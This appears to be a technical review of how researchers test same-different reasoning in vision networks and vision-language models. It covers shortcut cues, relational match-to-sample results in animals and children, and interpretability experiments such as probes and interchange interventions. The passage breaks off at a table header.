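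Models that did better on the original videos tended to do worse on the matching ones (correlation −0.51). When Luo and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model was right on both videos of a pair, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%. They compared these scores with a chance level of 33%, but a model guessing independently on each video would get both right only 11% of the time, so most models were only slightly below chance. They also replaced the video frames with blank white images, and models answered "same" 71% to 86% of the time, depending on the answer to the original question. The wording of the question alone was therefore enough to produce the answer that an invariance test rewards.

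A model can also appear invariant because it hasn't detected the alteration. A second question about the alteration itself can check this. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that models shown two views of one object could tell whether it had turned but not by how much. If a model detects the turn and still classifies the object as the same, it has discounted the change rather than missed it.

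### Matching colour, texture and shape separately

Tartaglini and colleagues built a cue-conflict test with 6,400 images for each of the eight ways two objects can match or differ in colour, texture and shape. After training networks on ordinary pairs, they recorded how often each network answered "same" for each combination. In the table, C, T and S stand for matches in colour, texture and shape. The top four rows show what simple rules would produce, and the others show median results over five training runs. The textured grey shapes have no colour, and the masked shapes are plain grey silhouettes.

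| Rule, or network and training images | None | S | T | T+S | C | C+S | C+T | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rule: all three must match* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| *Rule: colour must match* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *Rule: texture must match* | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| *Rule: shape must match* | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Transformer from scratch, coloured | 15 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 86 | 87 | 96 | 97 |
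| ImageNet transformer, coloured | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 34 | 81 | 82 | 100 |
| CLIP transformer, coloured | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 41 | 89 | 100 |
| CLIP transformer, textured grey | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 59 | 100 |
| CLIP transformer, masked | 0 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 47 | 2 | 100 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, masked | 4 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 92 | 7 | 100 |

An ordinary test contains only the outer columns, "None" and "All". The six columns in between show which rule a network's answers resemble. The transformer trained from scratch answered "same" to 86% of pairs that matched only in colour and to 15% of pairs that matched only in shape. Across all eight columns, its rate of "same" answers stays within 17 percentage points of the colour rule's.

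No single-property rule fits the CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes. It answered "same" to 9% of pairs that differed only in colour, 41% of pairs that differed only in texture and 89% of pairs that differed only in shape, so a colour difference was nearly always enough for it to answer "different" but a shape difference seldom was.

The row is closest to a rule that isn't on the list, which requires both colour and texture to match. It differs from this rule by 10 points on average, compared with 19 for the rule that all three properties must match and 21 for the colour rule. There are 18 rules that answer "same" when everything matches, answer "different" when nothing does, and never switch from "same" to "different" because one more property matches. An ordinary test set can't distinguish between any of them.

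After training on masked shapes, the CLIP transformer answered "same" to 2% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape, down from 89%. This fits the researchers' explanation of why transfer between families works better in one direction.

The two networks trained on masked shapes scored 98% and 100% on ordinary pairs but followed different rules. ResNet-50 compared only shape, as its training images encouraged. The transformer answered "same" to only 4% of pairs that matched in shape alone, although it had never trained on objects that differed in colour. Both rules fit the training labels, because all the masked objects were the same grey. The transformer's answers are closer to the researchers' definition of sameness, which requires all the pixels to match.

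### What becomes of the transfer scores

The row for the CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes supports the suspicion that comparing colour and texture was enough for its perfect score on photographs. The network trained on masked shapes scored about 93% on characters, and that score is less open to this suspicion because the network's row shows that it responds to shape.

The published rows don't include the transformer trained on squiggles, which has the highest transfer scores. It must use shape to succeed on squiggles and characters, but its response when colour and shape conflict is unknown. Like ResNet-50 in the last row, it might answer "same" to a red and a blue copy of one outline. The "different" objects in the coloured-shape and photograph tests also differ in shape, so its scores there don't show whether it compares every property. Running it on the eight existing test sets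 would settle the question and take little compute.

### Sameness in a single property

A tester can also ask the model to match a single property while the others vary freely. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) did this with shape in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*. Each image had four panels, and the model had to choose which of the last three showed the same shape as the first, so chance accuracy was 33%. A program cut the shapes out of photographs by thresholding brightness or colour, and most of the shapes have no name. People matched them almost perfectly in every condition.

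| Change between panels | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Matching by DINOv2's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| New colours | 97% | 99% |
| New colours and rotation | 90% | 94% |
| New textures | 78% | 42% |
| New textures and rotation | 58% | 35% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, lost 7 points from rotation, 19 from switching colours to textures, and 39 from both together. The combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate ones, so testing alterations one at a time can make a model look more robust than it is. DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, tolerated rotation well but fell almost to chance once textures varied. A small network that Eppel and colleagues trained directly on the task scored 100% throughout, so the images contained enough information to solve it.

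Gemini scored 77% under the hardest condition when the outlines showed familiar things such as cars and cats, up from 58%. The researchers think this suggests that the models rely on recognizable categories. But the familiar outlines were also simpler and less varied, and either difference could have raised the score.

Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, trained people and a network to compare objects on two relevant properties while ignoring a third. The network consisted of two copies of AlexNet, one for each object, so it didn't have to separate the objects itself. People learned better when shape was relevant, and the network learned better when only colour and texture were. On new values of the relevant properties, such as new colours, people scored about 80%. The network scored 62% after training on colour and texture, and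 at most 55% otherwise. Showing the two objects in separate images had helped Kim and colleagues' networks to learn, but this result suggests that doing so doesn't ensure they learn a general rule. The experiment is known only from a conference abstract, which doesn't report how well the network had learned the task before the test on new values.

Vision-language models may hold more of the necessary information than such scores suggest. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compared three models' internal representations of 36 combinations of colour and shape. The similarity values for pairs that shared a colour formed one cluster, and those for pairs that shared a shape formed another, regardless of the particular colour or shape. A model could in principle tell directly from these similarities whether two items share a colour, but the finding doesn't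 show that any model does so.

### How to build a combined test

1. Decide which properties must match and which changes don't matter. If "same" means the same physical object, for example, the test needs changes of lighting and viewpoint.

2. Use objects whose properties vary independently, and choose pairs separately for each combination. Eight outlines, eight colours and eight textures make 512 objects. If the tester drew pairs at random from these, 67% would differ in all three properties and only 4% would differ in exactly one. Holding some outlines, colours and textures out of training also makes it possible to test new values.

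3. For each altered copy that should count as "same", make a near miss that should count as "different" and changes about as many pixels. Score the two together, as Luo and colleagues did with their videos, so that a network gets no credit for a general preference for either answer.

4. Run simple baselines on the altered images, because an alteration can introduce a new cue. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a test of whether networks use shape to tell objects from their background. The researchers filled each region with a random texture or colour, and found that simple methods based on texture still did well, because each object now had a single uniform texture. They added images in which a straight line split the object into two textures.

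5. Write down each candidate rule's predictions for the eight combinations beforehand, including rules that require two properties to match.

6. Report the proportion of "same" answers for each combination. If only a full match counts as "same" and the eight combinations are equally common, a network that always answers "different" has an overall accuracy of 87.5%. To estimate the margin of error, resample objects instead of images.

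## Making the network compare one relation with another

In every test described so far, the network judges a single pair of objects. It can pass by measuring how alike the two objects are and answering "same" when the similarity is high enough. In relational match-to-sample, the network is given a sample pair and must choose, from two other pairs, the one whose objects are related in the same way. To do this, it needs the result of one comparison in a form that it can compare with another result.

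Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, explain why ordinary match-to-sample requires less than the relational version. A honeybee could pass the ordinary task by holding the sample picture in memory and choosing the picture that matches it. This works even for pictures it has never seen, because the memory can hold any picture, and the bee needs no internal symbol for "same". Lepori and colleagues list ducklings, crows and bees among the animals that can judge sameness. In the relational version, remembering the sample's objects doesn't help, because the correct pair contains none of them.

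### One trial

Suppose the sample is two identical green stars, and the options are two identical blue hexagons and a yellow cross beside a purple arrow. The hexagons are the right choice because they are the same as each other, as the stars are. If the sample were two different objects, such as a red moon and a white key, the cross and arrow would be right. The task is to find the option (*c*, *d*) for which *S*(*c*, *d*) = *S*(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are the sample's objects.

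A test needs both "same" and "different" samples. If every sample is a "same" pair, a network can always answer correctly by choosing the identical pair, without comparing it with the sample. Hochmann and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study of children that used only "same" samples.

Even with both kinds of sample, the task may not require a yes-or-no notion of sameness. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that an animal could estimate how varied the sample and each option are, then choose the option with the value closest to the sample's. The table illustrates this on a scale from 0 to 1, where the hexagons option has a variation of 0 and the cross and arrow option has 0.9.

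| Sample pair | Variation | Distance from hexagons | Distance from cross and arrow | Graded choice | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical stars | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | hexagons | hexagons |
| A moon and a key | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | cross and arrow | cross and arrow |
| A star and a star with one shorter point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | hexagons | cross and arrow |

Only the last row distinguishes the graded strategy from one that treats any difference as "different". A relational test therefore needs near misses as much as a single-pair test does.

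Lepori and colleagues gave vision transformers a two-choice version of the task. Each image contained two pairs of coloured shapes, and the right answer was "same" if the shapes were identical within both pairs or different within both. A threshold on the total variation in the image can't solve this, because the answer is "same" when neither pair contains a difference, "different" when one does, and "same" again when both do. After fine-tuning, transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 scored at least 97% on held-out images. A transformer trained from scratch scored 50.1%, although it reached 76.5% when it only had to judge one pair.

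Comparing relations was thus harder for the untrained network than comparing objects. The pretrained networks scored high, but this leaves Penn and colleagues' objection open, because the "different" objects in these images always differed in a whole colour or shape. A transformer could therefore have compared two graded estimates of similarity instead of two yes-or-no answers.

### Apes, baboons and pigeons

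The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983. According to Hochmann and colleagues, he reasoned that an animal would need a mental symbol for "same" and another for "different", so that it could label the sample and both options and then match the labels. His results seemed to support this. Sarah, a chimpanzee he had taught tokens meaning "same" and "different", passed, while chimpanzees without language training failed.

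Later results showed that success doesn't depend on having learned symbols, at least in the experimenters' sense. Penn and colleagues list chimpanzees that passed with some experience of tokens but no language training, and three orangutans and a gorilla that passed with no symbol training. Baboons and pigeons passed when each display held 16 icons, either all alike or all different.

One experiment suggests that the baboons relied on how varied the icons were. Two baboons and two people learned the task with 16 icons per display, and the experimenters then cut the sample to two icons. This made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different. Penn and colleagues point out that a graded sense of variety predicts this result, because two different icons have much less entropy than 16. A network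 that was perfect on "same" samples and at chance on "different" ones would still average 75%, so a tester should report the two kinds of trial separately.

Sarah's success has a similar weakness. In follow-up tests, she matched pairs of geometric figures by how many features differed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill. To rule out this strategy in a network, a tester can use two options with the same number of differences. For example, if the sample objects share a colour but not a shape, the objects in one option could share only a colour and those in the other only a shape.

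Penn and colleagues conclude that passing such a test cannot show, even in principle, that an animal has an abstract concept of sameness. They also want evidence that the animal can apply what it learned about sameness in one task to another. Baboons that had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn to judge whether two objects belonged to the same class, food or not food.

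The argument is a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof, but it could be made against almost any pass. Some baboons have learned the task with two icons after more than 35,000 training trials, and Hochmann and colleagues note that this much training might have made them more sensitive to variety. Success on clearly different pairs can't refute that suggestion, but success on pairs that differ only slightly could, as could success on displays with the same entropy but different arrangements. For instance, the sequences red-blue-red and red-red-blue both have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so a subject that matches only variety can't tell them apart.

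### What changes between the ages of three and five

Hochmann and colleagues gave the task to children, using cards that showed either two or sixteen icons. They placed the icons on two-icon cards vertically or diagonally so that children could not easily use left-right symmetry. Each child had eight training trials with feedback, then eight test trials of the kind shown in the table. Dashes mark ages the researchers did not test in that condition.

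| Test cards | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two icons | – | 54% | 71% |
| Sixteen icons, all the same or all different | 66% | 86% | – |
| Two icons, after training on sixteen | 54% | 67% | 73% |
| Sixteen icons, all the same or three odd ones out | 52% | 65% | – |

The three-year-olds behaved much like the baboons. They did better than chance when the cards differed greatly in variety, but not when the cards had two icons or three odd ones out. Sixteen icons with three odd ones have an entropy of about 1 bit, the same as two different icons, so a coarse sense of variety explains both failures.

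The averages for older children combine two groups. On the plain two-icon task, 7 of the 24 five-year-olds got all eight test trials right, which a child who was guessing would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing. The other 17 did not score reliably above chance. Nearly all of the perfect scorers' explanations referred to the relation, usually with the words "same" and "different", and none of the other children's did. Hochmann and colleagues take this to mean that children start to pass when they can represent the relation itself, perhaps with help from the words.

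The explanations are weaker evidence than the scores. When the researchers ran the sixteen-icon task on 98 adults, almost all of them passed it at once, but the reasons they gave did not clearly match how they sorted cards that mixed repeated and unique icons. The researchers concluded that the adults were describing a difference between the cards that fitted their choice, rather than a rule they had followed. Children may also explain their choices this way.

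Words seem to help children compare relations. Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, found that four-year-olds failed a version of the task in which the relation was being the same kind of thing. Four- and five-year-olds passed after training in which the experimenter named the objects with nouns. With unfamiliar kinds, nouns helped but adjectives did not, which suggests that the nouns drew attention to the kinds. Gentner and Christie (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues, agree that reasoning about relations between relations defines human thought, but they give language and other symbol systems a central part in it. It remains open whether a word supplies the symbol or only directs attention to the right comparison.

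### Object match against relational match

Vision-language models have been tested on two quite different versions of the task. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) gave the model a source pair and two target pairs of coloured shapes, and told it that exactly one target pair shared the source's relations in shape and colour. The instructions also asked the model to identify the features, then the relations, then the matching pair. Every trial has a right answer, so this version measures accuracy, but the model doesn't have to work out for itself that the relation matters.

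Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, instead measured whether a model prefers to match images by their objects or by the relation between them. They showed the model two sample images with the same made-up label, such as "XXX", then asked which of two more images was also an XXX. In one trial, the first sample was a row of blue circles sized small, large, small, and the second was a row of red triangles with the same size pattern. The relational match was a row of green squares with that pattern. The object match reused a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but broke the pattern.

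The models had to infer what the label meant. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that neither option is objectively correct, so a model that picks the object match has not made an error. Psychologists have given children a similar choice. In a task described in *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, a child sees blocks that set off music and must then choose between a pair containing a familiar block and a pair with the familiar relation. That task has no single correct answer either.

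Each image in the main experiment showed three objects in a row, with three possible colours, sizes and shapes. A row can have 27 colour sequences and 27 size sequences, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 trials. The researchers ran each trial twice, with the relational match as Image A and then as Image B, so a model that always answers "A" scores 50%. The table shows how often some of the models chose the relational match when they had to answer at once, and when the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

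| Model | Immediate answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, so these figures don't describe their successors.

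Larger models usually chose the relational match more often than smaller ones from the same family. Among Google's Gemma-4 models, the rate rose from 26.3% for the smallest to 100% for the largest. Minegishi and colleagues compare this with the shift that children make from matching objects to matching relations. The comparison is loose because the models differ in training as well as size, and the larger ones did not develop from the smaller ones.

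Scores near 50% are hard to interpret because a model could favour objects in half the trials and relations in the other half, or it could answer by position and ignore the images. Researchers could separate these cases by counting the trials in which the model chose the relational match in both orders, chose the object match in both orders, or switched when the order changed.

A model may also behave differently on different kinds of trial, which an overall rate doesn't show. When only size varied within the rows, Haiku 4.5 chose the relational match 99% of the time, compared with 63% when only colour varied. These trials make up a fifth of the set, so Haiku must have chosen the relational match on only about a third of the trials in which both varied. The breakdown may be unreliable, because it gives 83% and 76% for reasoning models from Google, too low to fit their overall rates of at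 least 99.9%.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 improved greatly on the same images when they reasoned before answering, so a low rate on immediate answers doesn't mean that a model can't detect the relation. Writing out a description may let the model put the pattern into words and check each option against it, much as Premack thought an animal would use a symbol. It may also change how the model interprets the question, since a model that lists what two examples have in common is more likely to treat the label as the name of a pattern.

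Reasoning left InternVL3-8B at about chance and slightly lowered the rate for Qwen3.5-9B. The commercial models are harder to compare because Minegishi and colleagues do not state whether these models could reason privately before giving an "immediate" answer. If GPT-5.4 could, its 100% belongs in the right-hand column as much as the left. The researchers also excluded answers they could not parse, and some of the reasoning results for Anthropic's models leave out trials lost to failures of the company's service.

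### Noise, more objects and counting

The strongest models were already scoring near the maximum, so Minegishi and colleagues made the relation harder to see by adding random variation to each object's colour and size. With the most noise, Gemma-4-26B fell from about 100% to 92%, the smaller Gemma-4-E4B from about 75% to 50%, and InternVL3-8B from about 25% to 10%. At 50%, Gemma-4-E4B no longer had a preference, whereas InternVL3-8B favoured the object match more strongly than before.

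The researchers say that the noise leaves each object's colour category unchanged, but they also report that colours become ambiguous at the two highest of their six noise levels. At the top level, a green object can look lime or yellow. A fall in the relational rate at those levels may therefore be due to the pattern becoming unclear. Size is a cleaner test, because the small, medium and large objects remain in order even with the most noise.

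Adding objects had the opposite effect in many models. GPT-5.4-mini chose the relational match about 48% of the time with two objects per image, 23% with three and 67% with twenty. InternVL3-14B rose from 10% with two objects to 83% with twenty. Pigeons, baboons and young children similarly benefit from sixteen icons. In both cases the reason for the improvement is unclear, because more objects make both the relation and the overall variety easier to detect.

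The relation also changes with the number of objects. Two objects can only be alike or different, so they can't form the pattern small-large-small. For twenty objects, the researchers adapted the pattern to two matching objects at the ends and eighteen others between them. Each number of objects had only 50 trials, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Minegishi and colleagues then replaced the colour and size patterns with number. If the samples were three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match was three green circles and the object match was five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match 99% of the time, Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%, all without step-by-step reasoning. Gemma-4-26B fell from 99.7% on the original trials to 57%, so a model that almost always chooses the relational match for one relation may not do so for another.

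### Could "all one shape" give the answer?

In the original images, a model could reach 100% accuracy without using the colour or size patterns, by choosing the option whose objects all have the same shape. The three objects in each sample share one shape, as do the three in the relational match, but the object match mixes shapes from the two samples.

In an appendix, Minegishi and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the object match so that it also used a single shape, taken from one of the samples, and rerunning six models with immediate answers. The cue wasn't necessary for any of the six. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4-31B stayed at 100%, Gemma-4-26B at 99.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B at about 89%, while InternVL3-38B fell from 100% to 98.1%.

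The control leaves out Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, and all the results with step-by-step reasoning. This omission matters because the only reasoning example the researchers print, from Opus 4.6, is ambiguous. It describes the common pattern as three identical shapes in a row and adds that the shapes are all the same, which the researchers present as the model extracting the relation. But the samples were three red circles and three blue triangles, so the colours were uniform too, and the example fits either reading. The large gains for GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 could come partly from noticing that each sample has only one shape.

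The controlled images still contain a second cue. There are only three shapes, the two samples use two of them, and the relational match always uses the third. A model that learned from the samples that each example of an XXX has a new shape could always choose correctly without using size or colour. The number experiment provides some evidence against models using this rule. The relational match there also had a new shape, so a model that always followed the rule would have scored 100%, but GPT-5.4 scored 82.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 93%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 99% is still compatible with the rule, and a model might use it in one task but not the other.

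Removing the cue would require a wrong option made of three objects in the same new shape as the relational match, but with a broken pattern. For example, two rows of green squares, one small-large-small and the other small-small-large, differ only in the order of their sizes, so neither the shape nor the amount of variety can reveal the answer. Such a trial has a right answer, so it tests accuracy. Running it alongside the original trials would show whether a model that prefers the object match can still recognize the relation when no familiar object competes with it.

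## Looking for the relation inside the network

Two networks can give the same answer on every test image and still work in different ways. To compare two pairs of objects, one network might compute a "same" or "different" label for each pair, while another might estimate how varied each pair is on a scale. A researcher who can find and change these internal values can test which method a network uses.

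*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* presents the first procedure as a small circuit that judges each of two pairs and then compares the results. If a network follows this procedure, reversing its internal judgment of one pair should reverse its final answer, whatever the objects look like. The circuit describes one neural network that generalized on the task, once researchers translate the network's activity into different variables.

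Evidence about the inside of a network comes mainly from four methods:

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | records how strongly each image patch draws on every other patch | where information can flow | what the information is |
| Linear probe | trains a simple classifier on internal activity | that the activity contains the information in an accessible form | whether the network uses it |
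| Similarity of activity patterns | compares the activity that different images produce | which images a layer represents as alike | whether the answer depends on it |
| Intervention | changes the activity during a run and lets the run finish | that the changed activity affects the answer | whether ordinary runs use it in the same way |

### Information the network holds and information it uses

Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes on the CLIP transformer before it had any training on the same-different task. The probes classified new objects as same or different with a median accuracy of 80% to 100%, depending on the object family. CLIP had been pretrained only to match pictures with captions, so it had no output for "same" or "different", and the probes supplied one.

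This result matters because a linear probe cannot compare two objects by itself. Suppose each object has one feature, with value 0 or 1, and a probe outputs "same" when *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *c* is positive. The totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must both be positive, and they add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. The totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) must both be negative, but they add up to the same sum, so no weights can satisfy both requirements. If a probe succeeds, the network must already have combined the two objects in some way that reflects whether they match.

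That combination may not be sameness. A rough measure of how varied the image is would also let the probe succeed, because the "different" objects in these families seldom look alike. The result also does not show that CLIP uses the information when it matches captions, or that the network relies on it after fine-tuning.

Information can even affect a network's final score without changing its answer. The CLIP transformer trained on squiggles called nearly every rectangle image "same", but its average score for "same" was 3.82 on images whose rectangles were the same and 3.45 on the others. Both averages were above its cut-off. A probe may also first detect information at a different layer from the one where the network uses it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cites an example from vision transformers that count objects.

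Researchers use interventions to test whether information in the network affects its answers. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a source image and store part of its activity. They then run it on a base image, replace the matching part with the stored activity, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts, that part of the activity affects the answer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a graded version that measures the probability the model assigns to the predicted answer, which captures partial changes that a count of reversed answers would miss.

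### Two stages of attention

Lepori and colleagues used all of these methods except similarity analysis on transformers that judge sameness. Their images contain objects made from 16 shapes and 16 colours. Two objects count as the same only if they match in both, so a "different" pair may differ in colour alone. Each pixel's colour varies randomly around the object's nominal colour, with separate noise for each object. Two red circles therefore never have identical pixels, so a network can't succeed by comparing single pixels.

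Each object fits exactly inside a block of four patches, so the researchers knew which patches belonged to which object and could measure attention between objects. The transformer has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. For 1,000 images, the researchers recorded what share of each head's attention from an object's patches went to patches outside that object. A score near 0 means that the attention stays mostly within the same object, and a score near 1 means that it goes mostly outside it.

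In the CLIP transformer, heads in the first six layers mostly attend within objects, with a peak at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair then rises, peaking at layer 6 when the network judges one pair and at layer 5 when it compares two pairs. When it compares two pairs, attention between the pairs peaks afterwards, which is consistent with the network judging each pair before comparing the judgments. In later layers, object patches attend almost entirely to the background. The researchers suggest that the network uses blank patches there to store intermediate results.

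They call these a perceptual stage and a relational stage. The stages are a plausible sign that a network compares whole objects, but the scores of other networks show that the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. The table gives accuracy for transformers with the same general design but different pretraining. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The rendered scenes are the kind that Tartaglini and colleagues used, and none of the networks had trained on them.

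| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Two stages? | Judging one pair | Comparing two pairs | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | yes | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | yes | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | no | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | no | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | no | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

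MAE has no clear stages but compares pairs with 93.4% accuracy, better than the ImageNet network, in which the stages are loosely present. DINOv2 has both stages, even on the rendered scenes. Its attention there brings the right patches together, yet its comparisons are no better than guessing.

Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining produces the stages, since the networks pretrained on the most images have the clearest stages. Comparing six networks can't establish this, because they also differ in their pretraining tasks.

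### Swapping one object's colour

If the first stage builds a description of each object, a researcher should be able to change the colour in that description without changing the shape. This is hard because no single number in the network stands for colour. The network represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers at each layer, and information about colour may be spread over all of them.

Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for representations of colour and shape. The method rotates the network's activations into new coordinates and selects some of them as a candidate representation of, for example, colour. It then adjusts the rotation and the selection until swapping the selected values between images changes the network's answers as the hypothesis predicts. They trained separate searches for colour and shape at every layer and tested each one on new images.

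In one trial, the base image shows two objects of the same shape, one orange and one brown, so the right answer is "different". The researchers replace the orange object's "colour" values with those of a brown object in the source image. If those values hold colour, and only colour, the network should now answer "same". The right answer for the source image is also "different", so copying its answer would not produce this change. The researchers also run the reverse case, in which a swapped colour should turn "same" into "different".

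The swaps worked for colour and shape separately in the early layers of the CLIP transformer. From layer 5 onwards, editing the object patches did no better than chance. This timing fits the attention patterns, since a network that has already compared two objects no longer depends on their separate descriptions. DINOv2 gave similar results, and the other networks separated colour and shape less well.

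The researchers point out a weakness in the version with two pairs. In half of its trials, the source image had the opposite overall answer to the base image, so copying the answer instead of the colour would also have worked. This could explain why success stayed at about 50% in the deeper layers. The weakness doesn't affect the single-pair experiment.

### Could the search invent a colour code?

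Distributed alignment search might find a combination of coordinates that changes the network's answer when edited, although the network never uses that combination for colour in ordinary runs. The search has this freedom because a rotation of 768 coordinates has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 adjustable values, and the researchers trained each search on 2,000 pairs of images. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge the criticism in a footnote, citing Makelov and colleagues (2023), who raised such a problem, and a reply by Wu and colleagues (2024). They say they followed best practice by editing the list of numbers that each patch carries between layers.

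The strongest defence of these findings is that the same search often failed. It had as many adjustable values at layer 8 as at layer 3 but worked only in the early layers, and it worked less well on networks with other pretraining. If the search could create a colour code anywhere, it should have worked as well in these cases. Testing on new images also rules out the possibility that the search merely fitted its training pairs.

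As a control, the researchers copied values from the wrong object in the source image. These swaps did no better than chance, so the values must describe a particular object and not the image as a whole. The control is only partly informative, because copying from the wrong object could still turn "same" into "different". It can fail completely only when the swap is meant to turn "different" into "same".

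The network may still use the code in a slightly different way from the one the search found. Researchers could check this by using the discovered coordinates for a purpose the search wasn't trained on. The experiment with invented colours and shapes comes close to this.

### Invented colours and shapes

A network that computes sameness for any two items should answer "same" whenever their descriptions match, even if no real object could produce them. Lepori and colleagues tested this by overwriting the colour values, or the shape values, of both objects. To turn a "different" image into a "same" one, they gave both objects the same invented values. To turn "same" into "different", they gave the objects two different sets. They invented values in four ways:

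| How the researchers made the values | Success in reversing the answer |
|---|---|
| Adding the values of two real objects | greatest |
| Averaging the values of two real objects | partial |
| Drawing each number separately from the range that real objects produce | limited |
| Drawing each number at random from a standard normal distribution | none |

All the edits worked best at layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. The comparison thus doesn't depend on memorising the 16 colours and 16 shapes, but it doesn't work on arbitrary descriptions.

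A similarity threshold may explain the gap between sums and averages. If the values of real objects vary independently with a spread of σ, two real objects differ by about 1.4σ, two sums by 2σ, and two averages by only σ. A network with such a threshold would easily tell two different sums apart but might mistake two different averages for the same thing. This fits the loose threshold that Tartaglini and colleagues propose for the CLIP transformer trained on squiggles. To check, a researcher could count the errors on each kind of edit separately. If a threshold is the cause, averages should fail mainly when the answer should be "different".

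Distance can't explain the third row, because numbers drawn separately differ by about 1.4σ, as real objects do. But drawing them separately loses the relationships among them, so the comparison seems to need descriptions with a familiar structure. However, the researchers put a single set of values into all four patches of an object for the last two methods, whereas sums and averages kept a separate set for each patch. Some of the drop could come from that change. The random numbers may also have been on the wrong scale for the network, so their failure is the least surprising of the four results.

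### Directions that mean "same" and "different"

To compare two pairs, a network needs an intermediate result for each pair. Lepori and colleagues looked for this result by training a linear probe at each layer to predict, from a pair's patches, whether its objects matched. The probe has a "same" direction and a "different" direction, and moving the activity along either one raises the probe's score for that answer. The researchers could therefore use these directions for interventions.

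Researchers took a pair of matching objects and added the "different" direction to its patches to test whether the network would then treat the pair as "different". Suppose both pairs in an image are "same", so the right answer is "same". If the edit changes the network's judgment of one pair, its final answer should become "different". As a control, they added the "same" direction to a pair that was already "same", which should change nothing.

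In the CLIP transformer, the probes became almost perfect at about layer 5 and stayed that way to the end. The edits reliably reversed the judgment at layer 5, but their success fell steeply after that. The control edits never worked. From layer 6 on, a probe can therefore still read the judgment from the object patches, but changing it there no longer changes the answer. The network probably passes the judgment to other patches once it has formed it, and doesn't use the copy that remains on the objects. Probes alone would have suggested that this copy still affects the answer in the later layers.

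A single pair of directions works for pairs of different colours and shapes, so the intermediate result doesn't depend on which objects the pair contains. The same was true of DINOv2. The edits worked much less well on the ImageNet, DINO and MAE networks. Halving or doubling the length of the added directions barely helped on ImageNet and DINO, the two networks the researchers tried this on. All three networks still compare two pairs with 88% to 93% accuracy, so they must solve the task another way, and accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

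This is better evidence against Penn and colleagues' objection than accuracy is, but it doesn't rule the objection out. A graded estimate of variety could also lie along a line, and pushing it far enough would also reverse the answer. The two accounts differ for near misses. A graded estimate should place a pair with slightly different shades of red between clear "same" and clear "different" pairs, while a label should place it with the "different" pairs. The colours in these images are too far apart for this test.

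### Training the stages into a network

All of these experiments used networks that had already learned the task. Lepori and colleagues also asked whether the two stages could help a network learn it. They trained transformers from scratch on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours, covering 32 of the 256 shape-colour combinations, and then tested them on the others.

They added one or both of two training signals. The first trains one half of the numbers at layer 3 to predict an object's shape and the other half to predict its colour. The second trains some heads to attend within objects at layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair at layers 6 and 7, and between pairs at layers 8 and 9.

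| Task | Extra signal | Training images | New images | New combinations |
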